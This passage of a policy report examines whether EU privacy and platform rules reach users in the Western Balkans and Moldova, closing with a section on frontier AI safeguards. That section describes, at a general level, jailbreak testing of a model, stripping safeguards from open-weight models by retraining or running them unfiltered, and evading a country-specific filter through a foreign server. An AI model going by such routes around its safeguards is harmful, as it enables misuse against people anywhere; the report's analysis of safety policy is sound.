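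| Website owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Immediate change in outside domains contacted | Immediate change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row is evidence of a small, brief Brussels effect. Sites in that group each contacted about 15 outside domains before the law applied, so a fall of 2.2 per cent is roughly one domain fewer for every three sites. The number of outside domains soon returned to its earlier upward trend, and by November 2018 this group was well above its level before the GDPR. Cookies, the small files that let a firm recognise a returning visitor, were back to their old level by October. They then fell in all four groups at about the time Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked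 tracking cookies.

Peukert and colleagues had no group of sites unaffected by the GDPR to compare these sites with, so they avoid strong causal claims. They also note that in 2018 many companies outside the EU did not know whether the law applied to them. Some of the fall in the last row may therefore reflect caution by companies that thought they might be liable. If so, that effect would fade as the law's limits became clearer.

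*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) compared how globally popular websites treated visitors in ten countries, of which only Germany and Spain were in the EU. The 420 sites that loaded in every country made an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site when visited from Germany and Spain, and 9.7 when visited from the other eight countries. On 119 sites, visitors in all ten countries saw a cookie banner, the notice that asks them to accept tracking, while 97 sites showed no banner in any country. Another 72 sites showed one in exactly two countries, and for 68 of these the two were Germany and Spain.

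More than a quarter of the sites seem to apply the EU's banner rule everywhere, and about a sixth show a banner only to visitors from the EU. Yu and colleagues call this a moderate Brussels effect, but conclude that EU law mainly protects people inside the EU, which they call a "Brussels shield". *RegTrack* (2026), which compared 743 websites from eight locations, also found more banners and less tracking in the EU. Much of the EU's advantage disappeared once the visitor clicked "accept".

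Neither study included a Western Balkan country. Although a visitor from Skopje could get either version of a site, a company that shows its banner in Germany and Spain but not in Canada, Brazil or Singapore has little reason to show it in North Macedonia, which is also outside the EU.

### What companies promised their users

A website can contact fewer advertisers without giving its users new rights. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) studied those rights using weekly versions of 693 websites' privacy policies from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these websites, 357 were popular in the United States and run by companies outside the EU. The rest were popular in Germany or the United Kingdom, which was then still in the EU. Between April and July 2018, the American policies grew longer by an average of 17 per cent and the European ones by 60 per cent.

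Much of the new text in the American policies applied only to Europeans. Human coders checked the policies of 150 of the American sites against nine GDPR requirements. In October 2018 the average policy met 3.0 of the nine for users in the EU and 1.2 for users in the United States. Fifty-eight of the 150 gave EU users better terms. Fifty-two met more than half of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans.

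Companies differed in how they treated users outside Europe. Google and Facebook gave everyone essentially the same new policy. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites and left the American one unchanged. Pinterest showed all users the same text, but its list of rights began "If you're an EEA user, you can" (the EEA is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask the company to erase their data, but by January 2019 the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

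The privacy professionals whom Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that companies whose policies give special rights to EU users would go beyond those policies in practice and extend the rights to others.

Two law professors at New York University, Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, reached a more optimistic conclusion. *Catching Spills* (2024), an NYU Law interview with them, reports that 75 per cent of the 177 firms they studied used exactly the same wording for EU and US residents. This need not contradict Frankenreiter's finding, because the same text can give two people different rights, as Pinterest's policy shows. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler also found that firms were more likely to extend protections that were cheap to provide. The strongest predictor of whether a firm extended protections was whether it had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that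 staff there may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously.

Peukert and colleagues' findings and Frankenreiter's can both be right, because Peukert and colleagues measured trackers on websites and Frankenreiter examined privacy policies. Removing an advertising tracker from a site's code can remove it for every visitor, and putting it back for some of them takes extra work. A right to deletion creates work for the company each time a person uses it, and the company can limit that right to Europeans with one sentence in its policy. Frankenreiter notes that his method would miss a reduction in trackers that a company did not mention in its policy. The changes that Peukert and colleagues recorded also came mostly from less popular websites, while Frankenreiter studied popular ones.

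The contrast fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that companies would be slower to extend whatever they can switch on or off by country.

Frankenreiter also tested whether companies gave everyone the same rights to avoid the cost of running two systems. If so, small sites should have been the most likely to do it, because a large company can more easily afford to keep its users' data apart. But among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, the larger ones were more likely to treat everyone alike. The sample is small, but the result fits a desire for good publicity or a reputation for privacy better than a desire to save money. A company that adopts a policy for its reputation can drop it when its priorities change.

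### Facebook moves its contracts out of Ireland

Until 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. Because that subsidiary was established in the EU, the GDPR would have covered all of them, even those outside Europe. Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* (2018) reported in April, five weeks before the law took effect, that the company was about to move 1.5 billion users outside Europe to a contract with the American parent company. About 370 million users in Europe would stay with the Irish subsidiary.

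Users who were moved could no longer complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commission or sue in the Irish courts. Facebook no longer risked a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for how it treated them. The technology policy researcher Michael Veale told Reuters that more lenient American privacy law would now govern their data, and that it protected information such as browsing history less well. LinkedIn made the same change that May. Both companies said users would get the same privacy protections whichever legal entity they had a contract with, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to apply the EU law globally "in spirit".

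Facebook extended some of its new settings to everyone, but not all of them on equal terms. It announced that it would use facial recognition only if users turned the feature on. According to a later US government complaint, recounted by Frankenreiter, people in the EU did have to turn it on, but it was already active for many Americans. The matter became part of a $5 billion settlement in 2019. The American regulator could act because Facebook had broken its own promise, but a user in Sarajevo had no comparable authority to turn to.

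Press reports in 2018 differed on where the new boundary lay. Reuters placed the affected users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, whereas the Guardian's report, summarised in the Benton Institute's *Facebook moves 1.5 billion users out of reach*, included everyone outside the EU, the United States and Canada. For its virtual-reality headsets and services, Facebook, now called Meta, has since published a more exact list of the countries whose users deal with its Irish company (Meta, 2023). This "European Region" includes Switzerland and all five European microstates, but none of the Western Balkan six. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, also distinguishes a European Region in its *Terms Of Service* (2026), and users outside it still have a contract with the American company.

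EU membership does not fully explain how Meta groups countries. Andorra and Monaco are outside the EU and have far fewer people than Montenegro, yet Meta groups them with France and Spain. Including a microstate surrounded by EU countries probably costs a company very little. Adding the Western Balkans would bring in far more people, along with the legal risk that Meta avoided by moving its contracts.

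### GDPR-style laws in the Western Balkans

The GDPR changed legislation in the region more than it changed the behaviour of American companies. Five of the six countries have passed a law modelled closely on it.

| Country | When the law was passed or took effect | Highest fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Passed November 2018, applied from August 2019 | 2 million dinars (about €17,000) |
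| Kosovo | In force since 2019 | 4% of annual turnover for serious violations |
| North Macedonia | In force since February 2020, with 18 months for companies to adapt | 4% of annual turnover |
| Albania | Passed December 2024, in force since early 2025 | 2 billion lek (about €20 million) or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Passed January 2025, applied from October 2025 | 40 million marks (about €20 million) or 4% of worldwide turnover |

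Montenegro was slower. When Bosnia's parliament voted in January 2025, Montenegro still had a 2008 law that was based on the EU's 1995 data protection directive and capped fines at €20,000. Its government had been working on a GDPR-style replacement for years.

These laws are a de jure Brussels effect, but exporters' lobbying does not seem to have been the main cause. The legal guide Chambers attributes the Serbian law to the country's EU accession process. Accession can also explain why Serbia copied most of the GDPR's duties but set fines that a large company would hardly notice. Albania and Bosnia, which legislated later, copied the GDPR's fines as well.

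High fines are of little use without a regulator that can investigate a foreign company and defend its decision in court. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google and Meta for the whole EU, had a budget of about €28 million in 2024 and about 250 staff. No regulator in the Western Balkans has comparable resources. In Serbia, Albania, Kosovo and Montenegro, the same office also handles freedom-of-information complaints, which take up staff time. Kosovo's agency had no commissioner for its first two years under the new law, until parliament elected one in 2021.

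Even a strict law can have little effect if it is weakly enforced, including in a large, rich country such as South Korea. South Korean law requires consent before tracking, much like the GDPR. Yet Yu and colleagues found that 76 per cent of the sites most popular there contacted at least one tracker, while only 1.8 per cent showed a cookie banner. By March 2026, regulators in the EU had fined companies 833 times for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, for a total of just over €3 billion.

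### Serbia asks for a local representative

Serbia has the best-documented attempt in the region to make large foreign companies follow such a law. Its law copies a GDPR rule requiring foreign companies that offer services to people in the country, or monitor their behaviour, to appoint a local representative. The representative gives citizens an address in Serbia for their requests and serves as a contact for the regulator, the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection.

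SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights non-profit, tested the rule by writing to 20 large technology companies in May 2019, three months before the law applied. In its letter to Google, *Law on Data Protection in Serbia* (2019), it asked the company to name a representative by 21 August. Google and Facebook missed the deadline, and in December SHARE complained to the Commissioner about both. In *SHARE files complaints against Facebook and Google* (2019), it argued that Serbians could not use their new rights if they had only an online form in a foreign language and a generic automated reply. It also said the Commissioner could impose a fine of 100,000 dinars, or about €850.

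Google complied after a long correspondence with the Commissioner, naming the Belgrade law firm BDK Advokati as its representative on 21 May 2020 (SHARE, *SHARE has brought Google to Serbia*, 2020). The flight-booking company eSky also appointed a representative, and Twitter replied that it was working on appointing one. The Dutch owner of KupujemProdajem, a Serbian-language website, already had one. Facebook did not answer the Commissioner.

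On 1 October 2020 SHARE filed complaints against 16 global companies that had gone more than a year without appointing a representative. Its announcement, *Complaints against 16 global tech companies* (2020), mentions Facebook, Twitter, Amazon, Netflix and Airbnb. Google was still the only technology giant that had complied. The law also allowed a fine of 20,000 dinars for a company's director. If all 16 companies and their directors had paid their fines in full, the total would have been around €16,000. A representative would probably have cost each company more than the fine.

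The fine can hardly explain why Google complied. Google may have cared about its reputation or its relations with the Serbian authorities. Either motive would fit Frankenreiter's finding that saving money is not the main reason large companies extend protections. Serbians benefited from its compliance. With the help of Google's representative, SHARE recorded the first successful request in Serbia under the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a company to remove information about them.

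Other companies have since appointed representatives, though none with Google's reach. The Commissioner's office announced two in August 2022, for companies in Singapore and Hong Kong. *Serbia* (2023), by the legal news service DataGuidance, reported another for the American technology group PAR. So some foreign companies comply, perhaps because their lawyers check the requirements of each country they enter. A company that ignores the rule has little to fear from the courts. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), Serbia's misdemeanour courts issued five first-instance decisions on data protection in 2023. Three were convictions with warnings, and the other two cases failed because the time limit had expired.

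The same weakness appeared when companies began to train AI on their users' posts. In August 2024 the Commissioner objected to a Meta privacy policy that had applied in Serbia since 26 June and covered the use of personal data to develop AI. According to *Commissioner's Activities Regarding Meta and X Corp.* (2024), Meta had not informed its Serbian users. The Commissioner also criticised X, formerly Twitter, for using personal data for the same purpose without notice. In the EU, Meta had postponed this training in June at the request of Ireland's regulator. X agreed in August to stop using EU users' posts after the regulator took it to the Irish High Court. Meta resumed its plan in the EU in 2025, so the regulator won only a delay and some changes. Facebook users in Serbia could not turn to the Irish regulator for similar help.

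### A reward for good data protection law

The GDPR gives governments outside the EU a reason to adopt similar rules, because it restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. If a German insurer wants a call centre in Skopje to handle its customers' files, the two companies normally need a contract with standard data protection clauses and an assessment of whether North Macedonian law would undermine them. The European Commission makes an adequacy decision when it finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The decision removes most of this work and lets data flow to that country almost as freely as between member states.

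Several small states and territories have an EU adequacy decision, which allows personal data to flow to them from the EU without extra safeguards. They include Switzerland, Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man, as well as New Zealand and Uruguay, which are far from the EU. Liechtenstein doesn't need a decision because it applies the GDPR itself. No Western Balkan state has one.

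Before finding a country's data protection adequate, the Commission must consider whether the country has an independent and effective regulator with sufficient powers. It also looks at how far the police and security services can read people's data, so a law that copies the GDPR is not enough. The process leaves room for negotiation. Schwartz (2019, *New York University Law Review*) found that the adequacy requirement gave the EU significant leverage, but that the EU applied it flexibly and let countries meet it in different ways.

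An adequacy decision protects data that comes from the EU, so it gives a Macedonian user no new right against an American company. The user can still benefit indirectly, because a government has to pay for a working regulator to qualify, and that regulator can also help the country's own citizens. The government also has an economic argument for the expense, since Lamprecht's evidence links adequacy to higher digital trade.

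Unlike the EU's data protection law, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, the AI Act does not generally restrict the sale or transfer of frontier models to countries with weaker rules. The EU therefore has no barrier to lift in return for a good law. The closest provision, Article 39, allows testing bodies in a non-EU country to certify high-risk AI systems for the EU market if that country has an agreement with the EU. This could save a Serbian maker of AI medical devices some time and money, but it does not reward a government for copying the duties on general-purpose models. Few companies in small states train models large enough for those duties to matter, so the government would bear the cost of supervision without gaining easier access to the EU market for local firms. For the Western Balkan six, the main reward for adopting such rules is progress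 towards EU membership.

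## Did the EU's platform law protect users in the Western Balkans?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what online services in the EU must do about illegal content and what they must do for users whose posts they remove. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other services since February 2024. Very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have extra duties. They include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The European Commission supervises their compliance with these duties and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

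The DSA is a closer precedent for the rules on frontier models than the GDPR is. Both the DSA and the AI Act place the heaviest duties on a few very large providers, require them to assess systemic risks and make the Commission their supervisor. Neither law has an equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions.

### Which duties stop at the border

The DSA covers services offered to people and businesses in the EU, wherever the company is based. Facebook must therefore comply for its users in Croatia but not for those in Montenegro. In January 2026 the European Commission (2026) told a member of the European Parliament that the law "protects users in the EU" against the removal of lawful posts.

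| Duty | In Croatia | What the DSA guarantees in Montenegro |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and action | Users can report illegal content and must get a decision | No right to a reporting form |
| Statement of reasons | The platform must explain why it removed a post or restricted an account | No explanation |
| Appeals | Users can complain to the platform free of charge, then go to a certified out-of-court body | No appeal |
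| Risk assessment (very large platforms) | The platform must assess and reduce systemic risks "in the Union" | Only the benefit of changes the company makes everywhere |
| Data for researchers (very large platforms) | Researchers can apply for data to study systemic risks in the Union | No data for studying risks in Montenegro |
| Feed without profiling (very large platforms) | Users can choose a feed that doesn't rely on a profile of them | No such choice |
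| Complaints to a regulator | Users can complain to the national Digital Services Coordinator | No coordinator |

A company can still choose to offer any of these protections in Montenegro. But in August 2023, for example, Meta and TikTok announced the feed without profiling for their European users only.

Of the DSA's protections, notice and action comes closest to covering users outside the EU. According to ANCOM, Romania's communications regulator, platforms must let "any natural or legal person" report content. Someone in Podgorica could therefore send a report if the platform showed her the form. But the DSA defines illegal content by EU law and the laws of member states, so a post that breaks only Montenegrin law doesn't count. If Croatian authorities order Facebook to remove a post, the order has effect in Croatia and possibly in other member states, but the post could stay up in Montenegro.

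Even a country that copied the EU's duty on platforms to let users report illegal content would need laws defining what is illegal. SEE Check's *Why the Western Balkans Need the Digital Services Act*, an article from a regional fact-checking network, describes a case in Knjaževac, Serbia, where a Telegram bot turned a woman's selfie into a realistic fake nude that spread through local groups. Serbian law had no provision on deepfake pornography, so a better reporting form would have helped her only if the image broke some other law or Telegram's own terms.

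The DSA does not expressly require researchers who request platform data to work in the EU, but their research must concern risks there. A university team in Skopje could perhaps request data on how false stories from North Macedonia reach Bulgaria, though it would have no right to data on how the same stories affect Macedonian voters.

The threshold for the strictest duties also leaves out small countries because only users in the EU count towards the 45 million. *Towards a Feasible Implementation of the Digital Services Act*, a regional study by Danilovska-Bajdevska, Wright and colleagues (2024), cites a warning that the threshold is a problem even for small member states. A service far below the threshold could have more than 300,000 users in Estonia or Slovenia and rival the national media there. In Montenegro, 300,000 users would be about half the population.

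A regulator in a small member state has limited power over large platforms. Romania's regulator, ANCOM, is the country's Digital Services Coordinator, and it states that in this role it "cannot take any measures" against such platforms. It can ask the Commission to look into a suspected breach, and it sits on a board with the other coordinators. Coordinators also appoint trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations in their own country whose reports platforms must handle first. A fact-checking group in Sarajevo can't get this status from Bosnia's regulator, because Bosnia has no coordinator under the DSA.

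### What regulators and users report

These differences are in the text of the law. Evidence of how platforms behave in the Western Balkans is more limited and consists mostly of complaints.

The region's six media regulators met in Athens in October 2025 at a Council of Europe event. *Regional Peer Exchange on Regulatory Approaches to Harmful Content Online* (Ćulahović and Kevin, 2025) records the meeting and summarises consultations that UNESCO had held in all six countries that June. Participants in the consultations said that platforms were hard to reach, that the tools for reporting content or appealing decisions worked badly, and that moderation often ignored local languages and circumstances. They also said companies didn't disclose how many moderators spoke those languages. Organisers of earlier meetings had rarely got platforms to attend.

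*Europe behind the wall*, an opinion article from the Montenegrin non-profit CDT, makes the harsher claims that reports of hate speech and digital violence go unanswered and that platforms deny fact-checkers access to data, but it gives no figures.

Such complaints don't show how much worse the service is than in the EU. Someone could test this fairly easily by sending matching reports from Croatia and Montenegro, where the languages are very close, and comparing the platforms' replies. The gap may be smaller than the law implies, because compliance inside the EU is uneven too. At the Athens meeting, Italy's regulator described two Facebook pages set up to share private images of women without their consent. The regulator had great difficulty reaching the company directly, although the authorities eventually dealt with the pages. The Commission has also accused Meta of breaking the rules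 on reporting illegal content, and both Meta and TikTok of failing to give researchers proper access to public data, according to the Romanian news site Informat.ro.

However, Greece's coordinator reported that cooperation between platforms and trusted flaggers had improved since the DSA took effect. This is modest evidence that the law gave EU users something that users in the Western Balkans lack.

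Governments in the region have been slow to write their own versions of the DSA. In research done between February and May 2024, Danilovska-Bajdevska and colleagues found that none of the six countries had begun to align its laws and institutions with it. Montenegro later set up a working group, which found that the changes would affect up to ten other laws. Several regulators also struggle to function. Ćulahović and Kevin report that parliaments often delay appointing regulators' boards, which blocks decisions, and that IT specialists can earn far more in private firms.

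### Moldova's election in 2025

Moldova got more help than the Western Balkans have had. It held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, during a large foreign-funded campaign of disinformation and vote-buying. Promo-LEX, the country's main election-observation group, found about 500 coordinated accounts pushing nearly identical content in three days of the campaign. Moldova had little legal power over the platforms that carried this content. Just Security's *How Tech Platforms Allowed Russia Into Moldova* explains that the country's rules covered only platforms with a legal presence there, which Meta, Google and TikTok did not have.

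In June the Commission and Moldova held a one-day exercise in Chișinău, where officials, fact-checkers and staff from Meta, Google and TikTok practised responding to disinformation and cyberattacks. The European Policy Centre's *It is Moldova's moment* calls the exercise the first of its kind. Moldova's electoral commission also met Google and Meta and worked with TikTok on an election centre in its app. According to EDMO, the EU-funded network that studies disinformation, the police signed an agreement with TikTok under which the company could block suspicious accounts within three hours instead of three days.

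Moldova also gained an indirect way to reach the companies, through the European Commission. Ciobanu describes the process in *#EUexplained. Digital Services Act (DSA)*, an explainer for the Moldovan site Media Azi. When Moldova's communications regulator finds a disinformation campaign or a breach of DSA principles, it notifies the Commission, which alerts the platform and reports back. Moldovan officials told her that the arrangement began in 2025 and would continue.

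The DSA still did not apply in Moldova. In the main political text, the joint declaration from the first Moldova-EU summit on 4 July 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2025), Moldova promised to write the DSA into its own law "as a matter of priority". The two sides would "explore mechanisms for cooperation" between their enforcement authorities once Moldova had adopted that law, which it had not done by the election. According to the declaration, giving Moldova access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which helps with serious cyberattacks, required the two sides to amend an existing agreement and complete formal procedures. The DSA channel, by contrast, seems to have been an administrative arrangement. The Commission could pass on a Moldovan complaint, but it couldn't fine TikTok for failing to protect a voter in Chișinău.

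The DSA did cover Moldovan voters living in the EU, because they were users in the Union. Moldova also had help from the Commission and from neighbouring Romania, an EU member state that shares its language. Romania's audiovisual council decided to notify TikTok under the DSA after the think tank Expert Forum reported coordinated fake activity around the Moldovan vote, according to Stiripesurse.ro.

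TikTok reported removing more than 9,300 pieces of content for breaking its rules on elections, misinformation and AI-generated material between 1 July and Moldova's election day. It also deleted over 134,000 fake accounts, according to Moldova Live's *TikTok in Moldova takes stock*. These figures don't measure how much the company missed. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, an international observer, reported that the platforms' response to notifications from authorities and civil society "was considered inadequate". Moldovan authorities were still asking for 443 TikTok channels to be blocked, apparently in the weeks after the vote, according to Moldpres, the state news agency.

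Moldova being outside the EU does not explain all of this. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland, where the law did apply, and finds the results "sobering".

The Western Balkan regulators want similar access. At their Athens meeting they asked for the European Commission's help in communicating with platforms, and the Council of Europe suggested learning from Moldova's experience. The Commission's November plan, *European Democracy Shield* (2025), promises to involve candidate countries more closely in the EU's network of election authorities. But when it describes election preparations under the DSA, it refers to cooperation with member states. Moldova's case was urgent because of Russian interference, and nothing obliges the EU to make the same effort for a local election in Bosnia.

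### Albania blocks TikTok

Albania's government shut off access to TikTok after a boy stabbed a 14-year-old schoolmate to death in November 2024. Their quarrel had reportedly begun on social media. Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed TikTok and announced a one-year ban on 21 December. TikTok said the clash had not started on its platform. Rama cited a survey of 65,000 parents, 90 per cent of whom wanted TikTok closed. Opposition politicians accused him of trying to stifle their campaign before the parliamentary elections the following May, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2024).

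Experts questioned the legal basis from the start. The government acted through a cabinet decision, No. 151 of 6 March 2025, which it described as temporary measures. The block began on 13 March, according to Alfapress, an Albanian news site, so it was in place during the May elections. The cabinet repealed the decision on 3 February 2026 through Decision No. 62, after access had been cut for almost 11 months. A court was due to hear a challenge by Albanian journalists two days later, AFP reported.

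On 11 March 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled that the ban was unconstitutional and violated freedom of speech. According to Reuters (2026), the court found that the government had not sufficiently examined the consequences of a ban or "convincingly proven" its case for blocking the whole platform. The ruling came too late to help users, who had already regained access after almost a year without it.

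Albania's cabinet imposed a one-year block on its own authority. The DSA also allows authorities to block a service, but under much tighter conditions. A national coordinator must first use its other powers. It can then ask a court to restrict access for four weeks at a time if a serious breach continues and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

Officials admitted that some people also kept using TikTok during the ban through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Albanian Daily News' *Albania Reopens TikTok After One-Year Ban* puts the number of TikTok users in the country at about 1.5 million. When the government lifted the ban, it cited new safety mechanisms at TikTok but did not at first publish the details. Perhaps the ban won concessions that a request would not have. If so, parents had no way to check whether those concessions were worth losing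 the platform for a year.

### Should candidate countries write interim platform laws?

A candidate country will have to apply the DSA when it joins the EU, but that may be many years away. People who want better protection disagree about whether the country's parliament should regulate large platforms in the meantime.

Zašto ne, a Sarajevo non-profit, argues against national rules for very large platforms in two advocacy briefs, both titled *Expanding the reach and impact of the EU digital regulatory and co-regulatory framework*. In the brief for EU institutions, it asks them to discourage such rules and any temporary regime that departs from the Digital Services Act (DSA). It warns that governments could use these laws to control information and censor critics. The DSA regulates companies' systems and procedures, and Zašto ne fears that a weak or politically captured regulator would target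 individual posts instead.

Zašto ne's other brief asks the platforms to voluntarily extend parts of the DSA to all six countries, including notice and action, statements of reasons, data for researchers, protection of minors and recognition of trusted flaggers. It also asks them to appoint legal representatives and points of contact. Zašto ne argues that a working reporting system would weaken the case for harsh takedown laws, but concedes that governments will probably legislate if platforms do nothing.

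Albania's TikTok ban supports the warning about censorship, although it came from a cabinet decision rather than a platform law. In a less drastic case, Moldova's parliament gave the broadcasting regulator more power over "false information" in July 2025 without defining the term. Just Security points out that the regulator could fine a Moldovan broadcaster but could not act against a viral post on a foreign platform. A badly drafted law can therefore restrict local media without affecting the companies it was meant to regulate.

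Ćulahović and Kevin found much the same concern in the UNESCO consultations, where participants objected to restrictive laws passed in the name of fighting disinformation. However, the agreement among these sources counts for less than agreement among three separate groups of researchers would, because Maida Ćulahović works for Zašto ne and co-wrote both the Athens report and the 2024 regional study.

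One argument for a national law is that platforms have no reason to act without one. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, studied foreign interference in Moldova's elections and recommended legally requiring Meta, Google, TikTok and Telegram to cooperate with the authorities, ideally under rules linked to the DSA. The observers' finding that platforms performed poorly in the 2025 campaign, even with the Commission involved, supports this. CDT wants Montenegro to adopt a law in line with the DSA and have an independent regulator oversee platforms. The EU's declaration with Moldova also makes closer cooperation between enforcement authorities conditional on a national law, so a country that waits to pass one may delay that cooperation.

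Zašto ne responds to the problem of incentives by pointing out that disinformation from the Western Balkans also reaches people in the EU, so platforms could count their work in the region towards their duty to reduce risks in the Union. Croatia's coordinator, HAKOM, has a practical interest in this, because people in Croatia can read posts written in Bosnia, Serbia or Montenegro without translation. But Zašto ne accepts that the Commission can't force platforms to extend their work to the region. The argument is also of little help to people whose problem stays local, such as the woman in Knjaževac.

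A national law may not make the companies comply either. Zašto ne expects them to resist DSA-style duties even in candidate countries that have such a law, just as most technology giants at first failed to follow Serbia's rule on data protection representatives. Nasir Muftić, a legal scholar at the University of Sarajevo, told SEE Check he doubted that any small country could regulate the technology giants alone, whatever resources it invested.

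A law can create a regulator and basic procedures without giving the government power over what people post, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. A 2025 study of Bosnia and Serbia, summarised by Ćulahović and Kevin, recommends starting with the tasks that the DSA gives to member states and leaving the Commission's tasks for later. Moldova's draft law, as Ciobanu describes it, does roughly this. It would regulate domestic platforms, probably under the communications regulator, while complaints about Meta or Google would continue to go through Brussels. Rudenko reported for the Moldovan outlet Logos Press that the ministry expected parliament to adopt the law in September 2026, and that a senior ministry official said the government planned no platform bans that year.

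This seems the better choice for a country with weak institutions, provided the law defines its terms and protects the regulator's independence. It gives the Commission an authority to work with and the government few new tools for censorship. It would not give a user in Chișinău an enforceable claim against TikTok.

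## Which safeguards on frontier AI apply worldwide, and which stop at a border?

AI companies' own documents from 2025 and 2026 offer a test of the market theory on frontier models. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning suggests that work on the model itself will reach users everywhere, while companies will limit anything they can turn on or off by country to the places that require it. The documents support the first prediction well but the second only partly, because companies have their own reasons to run some filters worldwide.

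### What travels with the model

A company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, tests it before release and often retrains it to fix what the testers found. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so the same model has the same safety training in Croatia and Montenegro.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly disables the safeguards. The statement does not mention the EU's AI Office. Users in Podgorica benefited from this testing, but it is hard to attribute the work to the Brussels effect.

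The same weights can still be less safe in one country than in another. If a company trained and tested its model's refusals mostly in English, they may be easier to get around in Albanian or Macedonian.

Protecting a model's weights from theft helps people in every country, including non-EU states such as Montenegro, because a thief could run the model without the company's filters and use it against people anywhere.

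### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to release its full weights by 4 November. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer builds skills such as coding.

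Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the decision in the context of growing fears that more autonomous AI could lead to more hacking. Maier, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), found Moonshot's account of the cut frank and unusual for a model launch.

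That choice affects every copy of the weights, whether it runs in Shanghai or Skopje. But it lowered the model's score by only 9.5 points, and the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Attacking software probably takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot was trying to improve those skills.

People who download the weights can also undo a good deal:

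- They can run the model without any filters that Moonshot puts around its own app, because those filters are not part of the download.
- They can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Forkast, writing about Kimi K3, warned that users can quickly remove an open-weight model's safeguards.
- They can teach it what Moonshot left out. This takes more work, since they need good examples of attacks and enough computing power to train on them. With a model that already scores 81 per cent, many attackers might not bother.

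Kimi K3's refusals were weak even before anyone modified it. British and American government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or attempting attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's warning that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. An American company's decision to withhold a dangerous capability therefore protects a small state for only a few months.

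Open weights also help small states, because no company or foreign government can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. But Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and few organisations in Montenegro could run a model that size themselves. Most would have to use it through a hosting company, which can set its own conditions.

### Filters against misuse

A company can easily switch off a filter on prompts and outputs for one country, but if the filter is meant to prevent misuse, doing so is dangerous for everyone. Suppose Anthropic blocked requests from Croatia for help with cyberattacks but allowed them from Montenegro. An attacker in Zagreb could connect through a server in Podgorica and get help attacking a hospital in Vienna. The company would also face blame in its largest markets.

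This probably explains why Anthropic mentions no exceptions by country in its account of Fable 5's safeguards. The safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. That requirement reduces privacy for a law firm in Tirana as much as for one in Vienna.

Anthropic varies its cyber and biology safeguards by customer. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a software directory entry, describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model as the public Fable 5.2 without those safeguards. Security and life sciences organisations have to apply for access.

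### Did the law or the practice come first?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie safeguards mainly to what a model can do, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon should get stronger protection in every country. SB 53 also requires a framework, and does not limit it to models that Californians use. But a company does not have to prepare the EU Code's documents for a model it keeps out of the EU.

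Developers began publishing frameworks before either law existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all more than a year before the duties in either law took effect. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. It also warned that competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

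The two laws are therefore not the reason these frameworks exist. They may still benefit people in the Western Balkans if the threat of a fine, which a voluntary policy doesn't carry, stops a company from quietly abandoning its framework when a rival pulls ahead.

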